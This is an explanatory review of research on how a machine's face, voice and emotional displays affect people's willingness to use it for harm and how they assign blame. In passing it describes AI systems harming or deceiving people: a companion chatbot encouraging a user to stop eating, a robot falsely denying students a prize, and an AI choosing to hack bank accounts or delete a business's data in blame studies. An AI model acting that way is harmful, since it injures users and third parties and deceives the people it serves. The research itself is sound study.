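# How an AI system's face, voice and emotional displays affect people's willingness to use it for harm

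## What is expressive design, and what counts as using a machine for harm?

Expressive design is the set of choices that give an AI system or robot a face, body, voice, personality, emotional display or conversational manner. Designers usually make these choices so that people find the machine easier to deal with. Psychologists and roboticists also study whether the same choices change how ready people are to use the machine for harm. The person who might use it this way is the operator, meaning whoever instructs, commands or supervises the system, whether a soldier, a police officer or someone at home with a chatbot.

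Suppose a drone operator has to decide whether to strike a group of people seen on the drone's camera feed. Software has analysed the images and classed the people as enemy fighters. One version of the control station shows that classification and the words "strike recommended" in a text box. In another, an animated face turns towards the operator, gives the same recommendation in a calm voice, answers questions and frowns when the operator hesitates. The people and the analysis are the same in both versions. In a laboratory study of this kind of decision, *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) had volunteers make simulated kill decisions with a robot's advice.

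The talking face differs from the text box in several ways at once. It has an appearance, and a voice whose pitch and pace can suggest confidence. Its frown is an emotional display. It is responsive, because it turns towards the operator and answers questions, and its calm manner amounts to a personality if it stays the same from one mission to the next. Text alone can do some of this, since written messages can be curt or warm and a chatbot can answer questions without a face. The text box is therefore also expressive, though less so, and an experimenter who treats it as a neutral baseline may be mistaken.

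Phillips and de Visser (2026), in *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, criticise robot researchers for applying the label "humanlike" to machines that differ widely in the number and type of their human features, and then studying the same reactions to all of them. These features do not all have the same effect. In earlier work that they cite, facial features alone led people to credit robots with feelings, social understanding and a sense of right and wrong. Arms, legs and hands mattered more for beliefs about what a robot could physically do.

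One proposal is to distinguish a system's design from people's response to it. "Humanlike" describes features that imitate people, while anthropomorphism is an observer's attribution of human traits or mental states to something that is not human. Either can occur without the other. People ascribe intentions to plain computers, and they sometimes don't respond to a carefully modelled face as if it were human. Even when a feature does prompt anthropomorphism, observers can interpret it differently. If a robot with humanlike eyes backs away from an approaching person, one observer may think it is frightened and another may think it is polite.

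### The machine's role and the victim

In the drone example, the machine is an adviser, which recommends the harmful act and leaves the decision to a person. It could also be an executor, which carries out the act on the operator's order, or a supervisor, which orders the operator to act. A fourth role is the objector, which protests, for instance by announcing that there are children in the building or by showing distress. The same face could have different effects in these roles. A face that inspires trust might make an adviser's mistaken recommendation to kill more persuasive, but it might also make the operator stop and check again when an objector protests. A lifelike executor might give the operator someone else to blame. It would then be what the engineer Mary Cummings calls a moral buffer, an interface or automated process that lets people distance themselves morally from harm they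 cause.

The victims also differ. Strikes and chatbot-assisted fraud harm third parties. A companion chatbot that encourages a lonely person to stop eating harms its user. When people kick robots or insult voice assistants, the only possible victim is the machine.

Harm to third persons is the main concern, yet many robot experiments measure how people treat the machine, partly because researchers can let volunteers smash a robot or switch it off while it pleads, but cannot let them injure a stranger. It is uncertain what these experiments show about harm to people. The 2025 article *Can chatbots teach us how to behave?* treats it as obvious that an insult does not hurt an AI assistant, but as unclear whether the habit of insulting one carries over to people. It is also hard to draw conclusions about third persons from how people treat robots because someone can be fond of a machine and still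 use it to hurt somebody else.

### Why people respond socially to machines

In the 1990s Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass argued that people treat computers as social actors, automatically applying the rules they apply to one another without believing that the machine is a person. One of the founding experiments, published in 1994, tested politeness. People tend to soften their criticism when the person they are judging asks for the verdict. A computer taught students a series of facts, tested them and praised its own teaching. Students who then rated the computer on the same machine gave it an average of 5.6, while those who used an identical machine in another room gave it 4.5. The computer had no face or voice and referred to itself as "this computer", so very little expressive design was needed to produce the effect. Other experiments in the series, which *The User-In-Context Framework*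 (2026) summarises, found that users favoured computers on their own "team" and applied gender stereotypes to them, even while denying that computers warranted social treatment.

Reeves and Nass thought the response would last because human brains evolved in a world where only living creatures gave off rich social signals, and a few decades of computing could not undo that. In *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, Heyselaar (2023) tested this claim by repeating the politeness experiment with 132 participants; the original had about ten people in each group. The ratings were 5.7 on both machines. Heyselaar suggests that people respond socially to technology while it is new to them and stop when it becomes ordinary. Alternatively, participants today may assume that all computers share their data, and so may have been polite to both machines. The replication also tested only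 politeness.

Evidence from newer systems also suggests that social responses to machines wear off somewhat. *Talking Past the Machine* (2026) cites work in which people's politeness towards AI declined during an interaction, faster than politeness between humans did. The early experiments, however, used computers with fixed rules, mostly in single sessions, and a current chatbot that remembers its user and adapts may sustain a social response for longer. Either way, a half-hour experiment with an unfamiliar robot could be a poor guide to how the same robot affects an operator who has worked beside it for a year.

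If the response varies, a theory should explain when it occurs. Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007), in *On seeing human*, named three causes of anthropomorphism:

- **Elicited agent knowledge.** People know a great deal about people, and they use that knowledge on a machine when something about it brings the knowledge to mind. A face or a voice does this.
- **Effectance motivation.** People want to understand and predict what is around them. When a machine behaves in ways they cannot otherwise explain, "it wants to" or "it thinks that" is a convenient explanation.
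- **Sociality motivation.** People want company, and those who lack it are more inclined to find it in things.

In the drone example, the designer controls the face and the voice, but the other two causes of anthropomorphism can operate even with a plain text box. An operator may think of the software as having a mind because they cannot see how it reached its recommendation, or because they are alone on a night shift. Removing the face would therefore reduce anthropomorphism but might not end it.

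### Minds that act and minds that feel

People distinguish kinds of mental capacity, so saying that someone attributes a mind to a machine is still too vague. In *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) collected 2,399 online surveys in which respondents compared 13 characters in pairs. The characters included a baby, an adult man, a dog, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot called Kismet. Most surveys asked which character in each pair had more of one of 18 mental capacities, such as the ability to feel pain. The answers fell along two dimensions, experience and agency. Experience is the capacity to feel, including hunger, fear, pain and pleasure. Agency is the capacity to think and act, including self-control, memory, planning and morality. God scored high on agency and low on experience. *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026) reports that,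 in this pattern, a robot has moderate agency and little experience, and a dog has the reverse.

The two dimensions matter here because they are linked to different moral judgments. Some survey respondents judged which of two characters would more deserve punishment if both had caused a death. Their answers correlated strongly with perceived agency (0.82, where 1 would be a perfect match) and weakly with perceived experience (0.22). Answers about which character it would be more painful to harm correlated strongly with experience (0.85) and weakly with agency (0.26). Gray and colleagues connected these results with an old distinction in ethics between moral agents, who can do wrong and be blamed for it, and moral patients, who can be wronged.

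This suggests that expressive design could affect people in two separate ways. Features that make a machine seem to plan and decide could make it something people can blame. A whimper or a frightened face could make people reluctant to damage it. Neither impression guarantees the other. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that crediting a system with competence does not imply that it has feelings or a welfare of its own.

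Psychologists disagree about how many dimensions the scheme should have, and *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) lists studies that found one, two or three. The correlations also come from comparing very different beings, only one of them a robot, so an experiment is needed to show whether giving a particular robot a sadder face would change how people treat it.

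### Obedience and the sense of agency

Many experiments on machines and harm are modeled on Milgram's *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963). Milgram recruited 40 men for what they believed was a study of memory at Yale University. Each man, acting as teacher, read word pairs to a learner strapped into a chair in the next room, and was told to shock him for every wrong answer, one step stronger each time. The 30 switches ran from 15 to 450 volts. The learner was an actor and received no shocks. At 300 volts he pounded on the wall, and after 315 volts he fell silent. If the teacher wanted to stop, the experimenter answered with up to four set phrases, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on". Milgram measured the strongest shock each man gave. Twenty-six of the 40 went to 450 volts.

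Milgram went on to vary the set-up, and *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (2025) notes that only some of his 24 conditions produced a clear majority who gave every shock. The participants may also not have believed the shocks were real. Caspar (2021), in *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority*, avoids that problem by having volunteers take turns giving each other real, mildly painful shocks. Each volunteer gets dozens of orders, so the experimenter can count refusals. Refusals are rare in the laboratory, and only 27 of the roughly 800 people Caspar had tested in earlier experiments disobeyed. With so few refusals, it may be hard to detect whether a robot supervisor produces more obedience than a human one.

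Caspar's earlier work also found that people who gave shocks under orders had a weaker sense of agency than people who chose freely. The sense of agency is the operator's feeling of having caused an outcome by their own action, as distinct from the agency that people perceive in a machine. Because people who have just hurt someone have reasons to play down their part when asked directly, researchers have looked for indirect measures. The most common is intentional binding.

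In *Voluntary action and conscious awareness* (2002), Haggard, Clark and Kalogeras had nine people press a key and hear a tone 250 milliseconds later. The participants watched a clock hand move round a screen and reported where it was at the key press or at the tone. Compared with trials in which each event occurred alone, the key press seemed to come 15 milliseconds later and the tone 46 milliseconds earlier, so the gap seemed 61 milliseconds shorter, at about 189. When a magnetic pulse to the brain made a participant's hand twitch involuntarily, the shifts went the other way and the gap seemed longer. Haggard and colleagues concluded that the brain links a voluntary action to its effect. Later researchers took a smaller shift as a sign that a person felt less like they had caused the outcome.

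*The sense of agency in near and far space* (Kong, Vernet and Farnè, 2026) casts some doubt on that reading. It reviews evidence that the shortening can occur without any intention, when people see one event cause another or can predict the second event. In the paper's own virtual-reality experiment, people judged the gap to be about the same whether they pressed the button themselves or the experimenter pushed their finger down on it. A weaker binding effect under a robot's orders is therefore uncertain evidence about felt control.

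### Attributions, intentions and acts

Suppose a researcher finds that operators think a talking face is more thoughtful than a text box. That is an attribution, a belief about the machine. Operators might also state an intention, such as that they would check the machine's recommendation before firing. Checking and firing are acts. The evidence gives little support for treating a change in attributions as a sign of a change in acts.

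Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes on Engagement*, made a chatbot more humanlike and tested it in several countries. Anthropomorphism rose in every country, but design choices that raised trust and engagement in one country could lower them in another. People can evidently see a machine as more human without relying on it more.

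Predictions of conduct can be just as inaccurate. Before reporting his results, Milgram described the experiment to 14 psychology students and asked how many people in a hundred would go to the last switch, at 450 volts. Their average answer was 1.2 percent, but 65 percent did. The students were predicting what other people would do, and Milgram allowed that a written description may not have conveyed the pressure of the situation. The same weakness affects any study that describes a robot in a paragraph and asks readers what they would order it to do. Distress did not always stop participants either. Many of the men sweated, trembled and stuttered, and some continued to 450 volts after saying they did not want to go on.

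## Whom do people blame when a humanlike machine does harm?

An operator may find it easier to order a strike if people will put some of the blame on the machine that carries it out. A humanlike machine can work as a moral buffer in this way only if blaming the machine leads people to blame the operator less. There is reasonable evidence that people blame machines for harm, and some evidence that they do so more when a machine seems to have a mind. Whether they then blame the operator less is much less certain, and the answer partly depends on how researchers ask the question.

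*Do people hold a humanoid robot morally accountable* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2012) describes an early experiment in which a robot treated people unfairly. Forty undergraduates each spent 15 minutes with Robovie, a humanoid robot, and could win $20 by finding seven objects in a room within two minutes. Every student found at least seven, but Robovie said they had found only five and denied them the prize. The robot seemed to act on its own, although a researcher was controlling it from another room. Most students argued with it, and some accused it of lying or cheating, according to the University of Washington, where Kahn works. In interviews afterwards, 65 percent held Robovie morally accountable to some degree. They held it less accountable than they would a person, but more than they would a vending machine.

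Kahn and colleagues thought people might come to see military robots as partly accountable too, even for accidental harm to civilians. An article on the study in *Time* magazine went further and warned that "if robots are to blame then, essentially, nobody is to blame". The experiment does not support that warning, because nobody in the room had told Robovie to miscount and the students therefore had no operator to excuse. The experiment also had no plainer robot for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the blame was due to Robovie's humanlike body and conversation.

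### Does a humanlike appearance change blame?

*Which Robot Am I Thinking About* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2016) tested whether a robot's appearance affects how much people blame it for the same harmful act. Participants read about four miners trapped in a coal mine on a train with no brakes. If the train stays on its track, it will hit a wall and kill all four. Switching it to a side rail would save them but kill a miner working there. The decision falls to a repairman, an "advanced state-of-the-art repair robot" or an AI. Participants learned what the agent did and rated how much blame it deserved, from none to the most possible. The repair robot's description was always the same, but some participants saw a drawing of a mechanical robot and others saw a humanoid one.

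The first experiment had 633 participants. On average, they gave the repairman 47.9 points of blame for switching the train and 27.8 for leaving it alone. They blamed the mechanical robot less for switching (24.0) than for doing nothing (31.4). The humanoid robot received 10.3 points more for switching than for doing nothing, so people judged it much as they judged the man. Malle and colleagues suggest that a mechanical robot makes people think of a cool calculator, and that they find it more acceptable for such an agent to sacrifice one life to save four.

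This evidence is weaker than it first seems. The direct comparison between the two robots was not significant (p = .11). A second experiment, with 941 participants, did not reproduce the pattern, and people blamed every agent more for acting. The pattern returned in a third experiment with 423 participants, but the difference between the mechanical robot and the human was not significant (p = .08). People also judged the AI like the repairman even though it had no humanlike body, which is hard to explain if a human shape is what matters. Between 23 and 36 percent of participants, depending on the experiment, rejected the idea of blaming an artificial agent at all. Even if the effect is real, it concerns which decision people blame a robot for and does not show that they blame humanoid robots more overall.

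Other researchers have found different patterns with similar stories. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, gave 195 students a story about a runaway trolley. The students blamed an AI more than a railway worker (44 points against 32) whether or not it switched the trolley. When the choice was whether to push someone off a footbridge to stop the trolley, their judgments depended on the act, and who had done it made little difference. In Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), *Who's to Blame*, blame also depended on whether an agent had broken a moral norm, and a violation raised blame equally for humans and machines.

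Malle, Magar and Scheutz studied a military dilemma in which a human drone pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI has to decide on a missile strike that would endanger a child. *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives* (Malle and Scheutz, 2021), a review of research on such life-and-death decisions, reports that many people are willing to judge a machine's decision morally. When asked what the agent should do, people apply the same norms to machines and humans. As the mine experiments show, these shared norms don't determine how much people will blame the agent afterwards.

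Smaller changes in a system's presentation often make no difference to how people assign responsibility. *Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023) found that people saw an AI assistant as sharing responsibility with its user even though they regarded it as a tool. The results were the same whether it communicated by speech or by touch. *Exploring Responsibility Attribution in Realistic Scenarios Involving Intelligent Agents* used a scenario in which an adviser gave wrong medical advice that cost its user money. Describing the AI adviser in human rather than mechanical terms had no significant effect by itself.

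An experiment with a real robot also found no difference on average. Kawai, Miyake and colleagues (2023), in *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots*, had 48 people play a game for money with a woman, a small talking robot and a silent computer. Each partner secretly followed a random sequence of choices, and the players earned less than they had been led to expect. They held themselves and all three partners about equally responsible.

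Among the people who played with the robot, however, those who credited it with more capacity to feel held it more responsible, relative to themselves. People were less inclined to see the robot as the cause of their losses if they credited it with more capacity to plan and act. This second result may not contradict the link that Gray and colleagues found between agency and deserved punishment, because their respondents knew who had caused the death. When it is unclear who made a mistake, people may think a capable partner is unlikely to have made it. That matters for human-machine teams, where operators often can't tell whether an error was theirs or the software's.

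### Does doing harm make a robot seem more minded?

A machine's harmful act could also lead people to see more of a mind in it, since they sometimes treat a robot's decision to hurt someone as the ultimate proof that it has one. Moral typecasting theory gives this some support, because it holds that people credit a moral agent with more agency than a moral patient, whether the agent does good or harm. Harm by a robot should also encourage anthropomorphism because it is humanlike behaviour that people don't expect. Research on dehumanisation suggests the opposite, because people tend to deny human offenders some of the mental capacities they grant to everybody else.

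In *Robots as Malevolent Moral Agents*, Swiderska and Küster (2020) tested these predictions against each other in three experiments. In the first, 125 people read about a care robot that either attacks an elderly man who trips or fails to support him. Readers credited the attacking robot with less agency and consciousness. In the second, 112 people saw a picture of the scene. They thought a robot swinging a club had less capacity to feel than one reaching out to catch the man (2.67 against 3.39 on a seven-point scale), but rated the two about the same on agency. In the third, 129 people watched short animations in which a robot or a human either kicked the man in the back or ran to help him as he fell. Viewers credited the attackers, both robot and human, with less agency, capacity to feel and consciousness than the helpers.

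These results count against the idea that hurting someone makes a robot seem to have more of a mind, but it is less clear whether harm makes it seem to have less. In the second experiment, a robot that just stood there scored 2.42 for feeling, no higher than the attacker. Perhaps people see more mind in a robot that helps, rather than less in one that harms. Swiderska and Küster note that the helpful robot's expression may have looked like fear for the man. The animations had no neutral robot for comparison.

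Viewers of the animations saw less mind in the attacking robot, but they judged its kick to be just as wrong and as deliberate as a human's. They did not rate blame, so the experiments cannot show whether people also blame a robot less when it seems to have less of a mind after an attack.

The viewers also rated how much the elderly man would suffer. Their ratings averaged 6.09 out of 7 when he appeared with a human and 5.68 when he appeared with a robot. If this difference held up, an injury could seem less serious when a machine inflicts it, even if nobody shifts the blame. But the analysis was exploratory, and the averages combine scenes in which the man was kicked with scenes in which he was helped. Because it compared a robot with a human, the analysis also didn't test whether giving a robot a more expressive face would make the victim's pain seem greater or smaller.

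### Is blame a fixed sum?

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* warns that companies could evade blame by attributing failures to their AI "agent". This assumes that the more blame the AI gets, the less is left for the company. But blame often is not divided in this way. Two people who plan a murder together can both be fully to blame for it.

To find out whether blaming a machine reduces the blame placed on anyone else, researchers have to measure blame for both the machine and a person or company involved in the same harm. Kawai and colleagues and Meier and colleagues did this, while Malle and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues asked for a blame rating for only one agent. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) is the most direct test because Joo varied how much of a mind the AI seemed to have.

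Joo first had 180 people read about AI systems that had done wrong in cases based on real events, such as labelling photographs of Black people as gorillas. Participants divided the responsibility among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government. Those who saw the AI as having more of a mind gave it a larger share and the company a smaller one. This was only a correlation, so Joo then ran two experiments.

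In one experiment, 163 participants read about an unfair vaccine-distribution system. Some read that it was called Tay, a tall 30-year-old who likes coffee and hiking and has a dog. Others read a description without this biography. All of them rated each party's fault separately, from 1 to 7. In the other experiment, 101 people read about an AI that showed violent videos to a small child. Some read that it was called "Tony", played the guitar and could make intentional decisions. All 101 again divided 100 percent of the blame among the parties.

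| Average fault assigned to | Separate ratings: plain AI | Separate ratings: humanlike AI | Shares of 100%: plain AI | Shares of 100%: humanlike AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI | 2.36 | 3.03 | 5.8 | 10.2 |
| The programmer | 5.78 | 6.13 | 22.5 | 25.4 |
| The company | 5.63 | 6.04 | 29.5 | 23.2 |
| The AI management team | not asked | not asked | 31.0 | 30.1 |
| The government | 5.02 | 5.23 | 11.2 | 11.1 |

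The biography raised blame for the AI in both experiments. When participants rated each party separately, nobody else's blame fell, and average blame for the programmer and the company rose slightly, though not significantly. The company's blame fell only when participants had to divide a fixed total, and that result barely passed a one-tailed test (p = .045). The programmer's share did not fall even then. The experiments also used different stories, so the response format may not fully explain the difference. Still, they give little reason to think that a humanlike AI would protect an operator from blame. Even "Tony" received only about a tenth of the blame, and neither experiment asked about a person who had given the AI an order.

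Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, gave participants stories in which an AI steals money by hacking bank accounts, and asked them to rate the blame of the user and the AI separately from 0 to 100. When the user had told the AI to hack the accounts, the user received 87 and the AI 47. When the user had only asked it to make money and the AI chose the method, the user received 50 and the AI 74. The ratings barely changed further when the AI had also set the goal itself. The user's lower score in these versions doesn't necessarily mean that blame moved to the machine, since asking for money is a much smaller wrong than ordering a theft.

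Other versions are more informative because the user's request stays the same. When Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had neglected security tests or ignored their results, participants blamed the user less, mainly where the user had asked only for money, and judged the AI about the same. Describing the AI as two components, a language model that plans and a tool that carries out the plan, reduced blame for that user from 50 to 28. So blame can shift even when participants are free to give everyone the maximum. Meier and colleagues also found that more blame for one party meant less for the other, whether the parties were human or machine.

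Splitting the AI into two parts did not reduce the blame given to the user who had explicitly ordered the hacking, which stayed at around 90. People therefore seem to keep most of the blame when they clearly order harm, and seem able to shift more of it when they set a goal and leave the method to the machine. However, Carro and Lagnado varied how independently the AI acted and never gave it a face, a voice or a personality.

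Courts often have to divide fault into shares. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 people to act as jurors in cases such as a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice, or an AI system that deleted a business's data. The jurors divided fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI itself. About 36 percent of them gave the AI a share in at least one case. The jurors then learned that an AI is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and divided the fault again without it.

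When the AI was no longer among the parties to blame, some of its share went to the user, the victim or both in 71 of 97 verdicts. If jurors had seen the AI as merely the company's product, the company should have received all of that share. Part of the shift is arithmetic, because everyone's share grows when one party drops out. But in about a quarter of verdicts, the user or victim received more than that would explain. One juror had given the victim 10 percent, the company 40, the user 35 and the AI 15. Without the AI, the victim's share rose to 25 and the user's to 45, while the company's fell to 30. So when blame must add up to a fixed total, some of what people put on an AI would otherwise fall on its user. Whether jurors saw minds in AI seems to have mattered little. Those who attributed more agency or feeling to the AI systems they use in daily life were hardly more likely to blame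 the one in the case (correlations of 0.12 and 0.11).

Whether blame shifts from operator to machine may depend on what people think each party could have done. *Moral reasoning in a digital age* (2024), which studied blame for an AI's wrong classifications, found that each party's share depended on whether it seemed obliged and able to prevent the harm. A face might make a machine seem more able to prevent harm without making its operator seem less able. The operator's controls may matter more than the machine's face. In experiments on systems such as self-driving cars, *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes* (2024) found that observers held people more responsible if they could in theory have taken over, even when they had no time to do so. An operator with an override button could therefore attract more blame than one without it, however humanlike the machine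 is.

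## Do people order more harm when a machine carries it out?

Operators may order more strikes if they feel less responsible for them or expect less blame. To test this, an experiment must let participants order real harm, vary who or what carries it out, and count the orders. The closest evidence comes from a set of experiments published in 2022, in which participants could have either a person or a robot give somebody else painful electric shocks. They ordered almost exactly the same number of shocks through each.

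### Ordering shocks through a person or a robot

Neuroscientists in the Netherlands and Belgium recruited pairs of strangers. One gave orders while the other was the victim, and they swapped roles. The researchers first set each volunteer's current by raising it until a shock to the hand was mildly painful.

In the first experiment, participants gave orders while lying in a brain scanner. On each trial they heard the words "you can decide" and pressed a button for "shock" or "no shock". This lit up a matching button for the executor to press. The executor was either a member of the research team or a robot without a humanlike shape, and participants knew that it would always obey. One video feed showed them the executor pressing the button, and another showed the victim's hand, which twitched at every shock. Participants earned €0.05 for each shock.

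In a third condition, participants relayed orders instead of making decisions. The experimenter called for a shock on 30 of the 60 trials, and participants were supposed to pass each instruction on to the human executor. A second experiment repeated all three conditions while scalp electrodes recorded participants' electrical brain activity (EEG).

| Average | Commanding a human | Commanding a robot | Relaying orders to a human |
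|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner experiment: shocks in 60 trials | 24.34 | 24.13 | 24.63 |
| Scanner experiment: felt responsibility | 81% | 82% | 56.2% |
| EEG experiment: shocks in 60 trials | 22.46 | 22.56 | 27.54 |
| EEG experiment: felt responsibility | 75.6% | 86.2% | 55.8% |

The 38 people counted in the scanner experiment ordered, on average, a fifth of a shock more through the human. The 48 people in the EEG experiment ordered a tenth of a shock more through the robot. A study can miss a difference because it is too small, so the researchers also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a real difference and no difference. By convention, a value below one third counts as evidence for no difference. The scanner experiment's value was 0.062, so the data were about 16 times more likely if the condition made no difference to the number of shocks than if it did.

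That figure is less conclusive than it looks because it combines all three conditions. In the relay condition, the experimenter's instructions largely determined the number of shocks, so we can learn little from it about what people choose to do. In the EEG experiment, the same overall test found a difference, but only because people gave more shocks when relaying orders. The best evidence that the executor didn't matter is that the averages for the human and the robot were so close in both experiments.

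The samples were also small enough to miss a modest effect, and most participants were in their twenties. The stakes were low, since ordering a shock on every trial earned only €3 per condition and the victim was a consenting volunteer who also took a turn giving orders. The number of shocks evidently depended far more on who gave the orders than on whether a person or a machine carried them out. Some participants ordered no shocks and others ordered all 60, and those who scored higher on a questionnaire about psychopathic traits ordered more (a correlation of 0.37 across both experiments).

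### Felt responsibility and the victim's pain

In the EEG experiment, participants felt about ten percentage points more responsible when they commanded the robot than when they commanded the human. The researchers' explanation is that people can shift some responsibility onto another person but not onto a machine that seems to have no intentions. The scanner experiment found no such difference, although its data could not rule one out.

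Across participants in the EEG experiment, those who felt more responsible ordered fewer shocks (a correlation of −0.39). But when a robot rather than a human carried out the orders, the same people felt more responsible and ordered just as many shocks. The correlation may therefore mostly reflect differences in character, and a design that lowers an operator's sense of responsibility might not lead to more harm.

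The brain recordings showed a similar gap between participants' reactions and their conduct. The researchers measured the P3, an electrical brain response that peaked roughly 400 milliseconds after the shock and was larger when participants saw the victim receive one. This increase was greater when a robot had carried out the order than when a human had (d = 0.49, about half a standard deviation). The researchers took this as a sign that people process a victim's pain more fully when they can't share the responsibility with anyone.

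In a control experiment, the victim's hand twitched whether or not the shock hurt, and the P3 was still larger for painful shocks, which supports the view that it was responding to pain. However, the P3, which differed between the human and the robot, did not predict how many shocks people ordered in the EEG experiment. People with a larger late positive potential, a later brain response, ordered fewer shocks, but that response did not differ reliably between the human and the robot. This fits the finding that people ordered equal numbers of shocks from each. The analysis also left out 15 of the 48 participants because they had ordered very few shocks or nearly the maximum, and their reactions may matter most.

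The EEG experiment also measured intentional binding by asking participants to estimate the time between their own button press and a tone that sounded with the shock. Shorter estimates indicate a stronger sense of agency. The estimates did not differ between commanding a human, commanding a robot and relaying an order, and the Bayes factor of 0.036 strongly favoured no difference. Participants did not press the shock button themselves in any condition, so the result does not show whether their sense of agency was high or low across all three.

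### Does giving the order make harm easier than doing it?

If delegation makes harm easier, it may do so whether the act is handed to a person or a machine. The usual evidence is Milgram's work. In one variation, another person gave the shocks while the participant looked on, and full obedience rose from 65 percent to 92.5 percent (recounted in Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard, *Only giving orders?*, 2018).

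Unlike Milgram's participants, the people who commanded the robot in 2022 were free to choose. The relay condition is the closest match to Milgram's variation, but in the two main experiments people in that condition always relayed orders to a human. Only the control experiment had people relay orders to a robot, and it had no human executor for comparison. It is therefore still unknown whether people are more willing to pass a harmful order to a machine than to a person.

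Caspar and colleagues compared giving an order with carrying out the act in two experiments. Women came to the laboratory in groups of three and took turns as commander, executor and victim. In one condition, the executor decided whether to give a shock and the commander only watched. In another, the commander decided and the executor had to obey. Whoever made the decision earned €0.05 for each shock.

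In the first experiment, 36 women ordered slightly more shocks as commanders than they gave when they chose and pressed the key themselves (31.57 against 29.23 out of 60), as one would expect if delegation makes harm easier. But in the second experiment, 33 women ordered fewer shocks as commanders than they gave when they were free to decide as executors (31.32 against 36.26).

Caspar and colleagues suggest that the difference came from whether the victim knew who had decided on each shock. In the first experiment, the commander gave orders aloud, so everyone knew. In the second, the commander's instruction appeared on a screen that the victim could not see, and the executor was free to ignore it. The victim could not tell who had made the decision, and executors may have taken advantage of this. The number of shocks ordered by commanders barely changed between the experiments, which fits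 this explanation, but it is still a guess made after the results were in.

If the guess is right, uncertainty about who made a decision could matter more than distance from the act, though nobody has tested this with a machine. A robot that plainly does only what its operator commands leaves little doubt about who decided. One that talks about its plans and seems to act on its own could leave victims and onlookers unsure, and its operator might take advantage of that.

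The sense-of-agency results were more consistent than the shock counts. In the first experiment, executors estimated the gap between the key press and the tone at 437 milliseconds on average when they chose freely and 487 when they obeyed orders. Commanders estimated it at 477 milliseconds when they gave the order and 475 when they only watched. By this measure, commanders felt no more agency when they ordered a shock than when they watched someone else decide to give one. But they rated themselves 81.5 percent responsible, which was not significantly lower than the 89 percent for executors who chose freely.

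Caspar and colleagues trust the time estimates more, because commanders may say they feel responsible only because they know they ought to. A simpler possible explanation is that the commanders in this experiment did not move their hands. In the second experiment, they pressed a key to send the order, and their estimates still did not depend on whether the executor had to obey. But those intervals were longer because they included the executor's reaction time, so they could not be compared directly with the executors' own. Given the doubts about whether such estimates measure agency at all, the commanders' statements about their responsibility deserve at least as much weight.

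Brain scans give some further support to the idea that delegation dulls people's reaction to a victim. The 2022 researchers compared their participants with a separate group from an earlier experiment who had pressed the shock button themselves. Some regions associated with empathy responded more strongly to a shock in people who had freely chosen and delivered it than in people who had ordered a human to deliver it. Responses in people who had ordered a robot to deliver it did not differ significantly from those in people who had pressed the button. The two groups also did not differ significantly in the number of shocks they gave, but the Bayes factors were close to one, so they favoured neither a difference nor the absence of one.

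### Why a humanlike executor might still matter

In the shock experiments, people ordered the same amount of harm through a plain robot as through a real person. A machine with a face and a voice would presumably seem more human than the robot and less human than the person, so the simplest prediction is that people would order the same amount of harm through it too.

That prediction may be wrong. The human executor was hardly expressive. Participants mainly saw someone press a button on a video feed, and they never had to wonder whether that person would obey. An expressive machine could greet the order warmly, look confident or seem pleased when the job was done. It could also lower its operator's sense of responsibility, as the human executor apparently did in the EEG experiment. That reduced sense of responsibility didn't change how people behaved over a few dozen mild shocks, but it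 might over months of more serious decisions.

Several experiments have tested one part of this idea, that people feel less in control beside a machine that seems to have intentions. In *Attribution of intentional agency towards robots reduces one’s own sense of agency*, Ciardo, Beyer and colleagues (2020) had 30 people play a game with Cozmo, a small wheeled toy robot. A balloon grew on a screen, and the player had to stop it before it hit a pin. Players lost points when they stopped the balloon, but fewer if they stopped it later, and they lost the most if it burst. In some rounds Cozmo was asleep. In others it was awake and could also stop the balloon, in which case the player lost no points.

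When players stopped the balloon themselves, they rated their control over the result at 6.50 out of 8 if Cozmo was asleep and 6.23 if it could have acted. They had lost slightly fewer points in the rounds when Cozmo could act, so worse results cannot explain the drop. *Reduced Sense of Agency in Human-Robot interaction*, by Ciardo, De Tommaso and colleagues, had reported almost the same drop with 18 people. In another experiment in the 2020 series, Ciardo and colleagues replaced the robot with an air pump that sometimes stopped inflating the balloon. This did not significantly reduce players' sense of control (5.72, against 5.82 with a working pump). When another 30 people played once with Cozmo and once with a human whose face was hidden, both partners reduced players' sense of control by a similar amount.

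Ciardo and colleagues conclude that people treated Cozmo as having its own intentions. On this account, thinking about what a partner might do interferes with people's planning of their own actions, so they feel less in control of the result. The comparison with the pump fits this account, but the pump and the robot differed in many other ways, and different people played with each.

A physical robot may not be necessary. In *Working with an Online Artificial Partner Enhances Implicit and Reduces Explicit Sense* (2026), Le, Burke and Bayliss ran a similar game online, with a growing circle in place of the balloon. The partner was "Bobby", a computer program shown as a smiling emoji. Among 123 people, average ratings of control fell from 68.66 out of 100 when they played alone to 63.45 when Bobby could also act (d = 0.28). In a second experiment with 102 people, the average fell from 71.56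 to 61.98 (d = 0.58).

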